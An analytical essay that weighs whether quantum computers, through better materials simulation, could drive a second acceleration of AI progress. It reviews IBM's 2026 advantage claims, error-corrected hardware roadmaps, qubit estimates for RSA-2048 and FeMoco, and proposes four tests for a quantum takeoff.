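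IBM's main claim lasted less than four months. Qiu and colleagues traced the weakness to the error checks, which covered the early part of the circuit so well that 313 of the 314 T gates had to go into the last 23 of its 73 layers, where they added little work for an ordinary computer. This trade-off isn't a general law, so a better design might be both checkable and hard to simulate.

IBM presented two other results in July, and both are closer to useful science. In one, the company Qedma and its partners tracked how the magnetisation of a quantum system with up to 74 qubits changed. Ivezic (2026), in *IBM Declares a "Quantum Advantage Era." The Three Papers Make Different Claims*, explains that classical calculations on 12,888 nodes of the Fugaku supercomputer began to give different results from each other partway through. Two of Quantinuum's ion computers reproduced the signal at selected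 points, so a fault in IBM's chip probably didn't cause it. However, the hardest results rely on an extrapolation that could introduce bias. The other result, by Algorithmiq, has no firm limit on its possible error.

Physicists outside IBM disagree more about what to call the experiments than about the experiments themselves. *Has quantum advantage been achieved?* (Hangleiter, 2026) argues that it has, but that demonstrations still have loopholes in how well they scale and how well they can be verified. Jens Eisert of the Free University of Berlin thinks people become more confident of quantum advantage over time, without a single moment of proof. John Preskill of Caltech argued in *Beyond NISQ* (2025) that machines of broad practical value will need error correction. He left open the question of what a computer that could do a million reliable operations would be useful for.

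For a takeoff, usefulness matters more than the label. Nobody needs the random-looking strings that IBM's main experiment produced. Vellante (2026) reports in *IBM Quantum and the race to make scientific advantage useful to industry* that IBM now wants to show an effect on industry by 2028, but he expects such effects to remain years away.

### What IBM plans and what useful tasks need

IBM still plans to deliver Starling, its first large error-corrected computer, in 2029. IBM (2025) said in June that Starling would run 100 million operations on 200 logical qubits. IBM's roadmap gives the same figures, as did EconoTimes' *IBM Targets 2029 Starling System With About 200 Logical Qubits* in late November. The roadmap dates the next machine, Blue Jay, to 2033 or later.

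Before Starling, IBM had planned to link nine of its Nighthawk processors in 2027, but it will now link two larger ones, according to Holwerda (2026), in *IBM to offer access to a dual-processor quantum system in 2027*. The total number of qubits stays the same, but IBM will get less practice at connecting chips, which Starling will depend on. The next version of Nighthawk is meant to run 10,000 operations accurately, and Starling would have to run 10,000 times as many. Gradual improvements to Nighthawk won't be enough, because Starling needs full error correction.

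The best-studied large task for a quantum computer is breaking RSA-2048, a common form of encryption, by factoring a 2,048-bit number. This would not advance AI research, but it is a good benchmark because researchers have worked out in detail the computing resources it requires. They usually count Toffoli gates, which flip one qubit if two others are both 1 and are among the operations that take the most resources to protect from errors.

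A standard example in chemistry is FeMoco, a cluster of iron, molybdenum and sulphur atoms in the enzyme that bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Industry makes ammonia for fertiliser at high temperature and pressure, so chemists would like to know how the enzyme works without them. In 2021, Joonho Lee and colleagues estimated in *Even more efficient quantum computations of chemistry through tensor hypercontraction* that simulating FeMoco would take about four million physical qubits and just under four days. Later methods have reduced these requirements.

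| Machine or task | Logical qubits | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Starling, planned for 2029 | 200 | 100 million gates |
| Blue Jay, planned for 2033 or later | 2,000 | 1 billion gates |
| Breaking RSA-2048, 2025 estimate | About 1,400 | Billions of Toffoli gates |
| Breaking RSA-2048, November 2026 estimate | 2,358 | 0.98 billion Toffoli gates |
| Simulating FeMoco, 2021 estimate | About 2,100 | About 5 billion Toffoli gates |

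Starling is too small for any of these tasks. Blue Jay comes close to the newest RSA estimate, but less close than the table suggests, because each Toffoli gate takes several simpler gates. On IBM's schedule, a quantum computer that could simulate FeMoco is unlikely before the mid-2030s. If language models set off an intelligence explosion by 2030, quantum computers will have had almost no part in it.

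However, the requirements are falling quickly. In 2019 the best estimate for RSA-2048 was 20 million physical qubits running for eight hours. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) reduced this to under a million qubits running for less than a week. Using the same hardware model, *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026) reduces the time to 2.66 days on a million qubits.

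It also gives a far lower figure, 51,703 physical qubits running for 13.5 hours, for a different design that uses "cat qubits", which rarely suffer one of the two main kinds of error and so need less correction. Nobody has built a machine like this near that scale. Codes that need even fewer qubits exist in simulation. *Mitten Codes* (Ivezic, 2026) describes one that fits 195 logical qubits into 975 physical ones, again not counting those used for checking. It failed twice in 15 billion simulated operations.

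Better theory alone has reduced the number of qubits needed at least 20-fold in six years. If this continued, useful machines could arrive sooner than IBM's roadmap implies.

### From better simulations to faster AI

A quantum computer large enough for FeMoco would still have to compete with other ways of finding new materials.

Conventional simulations already work well for many substances. The most common method, density functional theory, approximates the interactions between electrons. The approximation is often poor when electrons strongly affect each other's behaviour, as in FeMoco and many magnets and superconductors. An AI model trained on the results learns the same errors. Accurate data from quantum computers would be most valuable for these substances.

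However, AI models need a lot of data. A dataset that Meta and its partners released in 2025 contains more than 100 million density functional calculations. If each quantum simulation took four days, one machine could finish about 90 a year. Even a machine a thousand times faster would take more than a thousand years to produce 100 million. Smaller molecules would take less time, and a few accurate results might be enough to correct a model trained mostly on data from faster, less accurate methods. The most important unknown is probably whether a small set of corrections would carry over to thousands of other materials.

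Experiments also provide accurate data. If an automated laboratory can make a material and measure it in a day, a four-day simulation is useful mainly for materials that are hard to make or measure.

Classical methods are also improving. *QSim-Arena* (2026) notes that they have repeatedly narrowed the lead of quantum simulations that seemed beyond classical computers, including one on 127 superconducting qubits.

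The materials that quantum computers are best suited to study may not be the ones AI needs. Conventional computers can simulate silicon relatively easily. A better catalyst for ammonia could save a good deal of energy, since ammonia production uses 1 to 2% of the world's supply, but it wouldn't make chips faster. A room-temperature superconductor might help much more, though nobody knows whether one exists that engineers could use in a chip.

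Manufacturing would take longer than the simulation. Researchers were studying hafnium-based insulators for transistors in the 1990s, and Intel began selling processors that used them in 2007. If a new chip material took two years to find and ten years to bring into mass production, a quantum computer that made the search instant would cut the total from 12 years to 10. If conventional AI had already cut the search to six months, the quantum computer would save only those six months.

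This calculation assumes that somebody would have found the material anyway. A quantum computer could matter much more if it found a material that other methods would have missed for decades.

Drugs are an even slower route. A new drug usually takes more than ten years to reach patients, and about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, mostly because they don't work well enough or aren't safe. Simulating more exactly how a drug binds to its target would prevent only some of these failures. Better medicines would help patients greatly but would hardly affect the speed of AI research.

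### How much AI helps to build quantum computers

AI could make any of this possible sooner. A more accurate decoder, such as Google's error-finding AI, AlphaQubit, lets engineers reach the same reliability with fewer physical qubits. But decoding doesn't always need AI. Ivezic (2026) reports in *IonQ's Real-Time Decoder Runs on a Single Laptop CPU* that a decoder running on twelve MacBook cores kept up with a simulated ion computer of 408 logical qubits. IBM said in November that its own decoder performed at about the level Starling will need.

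AI has also improved quantum circuits. Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor-Quantum reduces the number of T gates in a circuit, which take a lot of resources to protect from errors. It represents part of the calculation as a three-dimensional table of numbers, then plays a game of reducing the table to zeros in as few moves as possible. Each move subtracts a simple pattern and corresponds to a T gate. The system matched the best human designs for some of the arithmetic used in breaking encryption and simulating molecules.

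Language models can do related work. In *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026), AI agents wrote a computer-checked proof that a particular quantum circuit would break RSA-2048. The circuit uses 6,190 logical qubits and 2.7 billion Toffoli gates, so it is far from the most efficient, but the proof removes much of the risk of a hidden mistake. Since models are now so good at mathematics, they seem most likely to help soon with the theory of quantum computing. Cutting the number of qubits needed by a factor of twenty helps as much as building a machine twenty times larger, and it requires no new hardware.

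Hardware will be harder to speed up. In August, IBM (2026) connected two of the refrigerator modules it is developing for Starling, which will need about twelve. The pair took almost five days to cool to 4 kelvin, and quantum chips have to be even colder. A team that had to warm and recool the system for each new design could test at most about 70 designs a year, no matter how many AI researchers it had. Smaller refrigerators and better simulations of the chips would allow more tests, but engineers would still have to make each chip.

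AI's help in building quantum computers also makes it harder to call the result a separate takeoff. If millions of AIs working as researchers design a working quantum computer in 2032, the machine is a product of the first takeoff, just like any better chip they design.

### What would make a quantum takeoff a second event

If language models set off an explosion first, quantum computers could cause a second takeoff only after the first had slowed down. They might still be useful while AI progress was accelerating, but they would then be contributing to the first takeoff.

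In the most favourable case, a modest quantum contribution could have a very large effect. AI would already be doing nearly all AI research, but progress would have levelled off for lack of computing power. If a quantum simulation then led to a material that cut the energy used by chips 100-fold, companies could run far more experiments with the same power supply. The feedback loop of AI improving AI, which had been just too weak to accelerate, might then do so.

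If language models never set off an explosion, quantum computing would have to do much more to cause one. A quantum computer doesn't choose research questions or write training software, so people or weaker AI systems would still have to do both. Better materials would also have to outpace ordinary progress. At the recent rate of 49% a year, chips improve about 54-fold in value for money over ten years. A discovery that took ten years to reach the market and made chips 10 times better would accelerate progress only if the gain came on top of the usual improvement or after that improvement had slowed.

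A claim that a second, quantum takeoff had happened should pass four tests:

1. AI progress had clearly slowed for at least two years, measured by how long effective compute took to double.
2. It then accelerated so much that several years of progress at the slower pace took only months.
3. Most of the acceleration would not have happened without quantum computers.
4. Nobody could match the quantum contribution with ordinary computers after a year of serious attempts.

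The fourth test is included because of what happened to IBM's claim in 2026. A quantum computer can seem necessary when nobody has had a strong reason to look for another method.

The third test is the hardest to apply. If quantum computers speed up AI research directly, we could compare companies that have them with companies that don't. Suppose effective compute doubles once a year during the slowdown, and companies with quantum computers then reach eight doublings a year, making three years of progress at the old rate in four and a half months. If companies without them stay at one doubling a year, the quantum computers probably made the difference. If they also speed up, to six doublings a year, something else caused most of the acceleration.

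This comparison fails if the benefit comes through a new material, because every company can buy chips made with it. Researchers could instead take an AI model whose training data ends before the discovery, give it the same budget as the quantum project, and see whether it finds the material by conventional means. If it does, the quantum computer saved time but was not essential.

We may get evidence about the quantum forecast well before a takeoff is possible. If Starling arrives in 2029, it will be too small to simulate FeMoco, but it might simulate simpler systems that ordinary computers still can't. The forecast would gain support if a chip or battery manufacturer changed what it made because of such a result, and if classical methods could not reproduce the result within a year.
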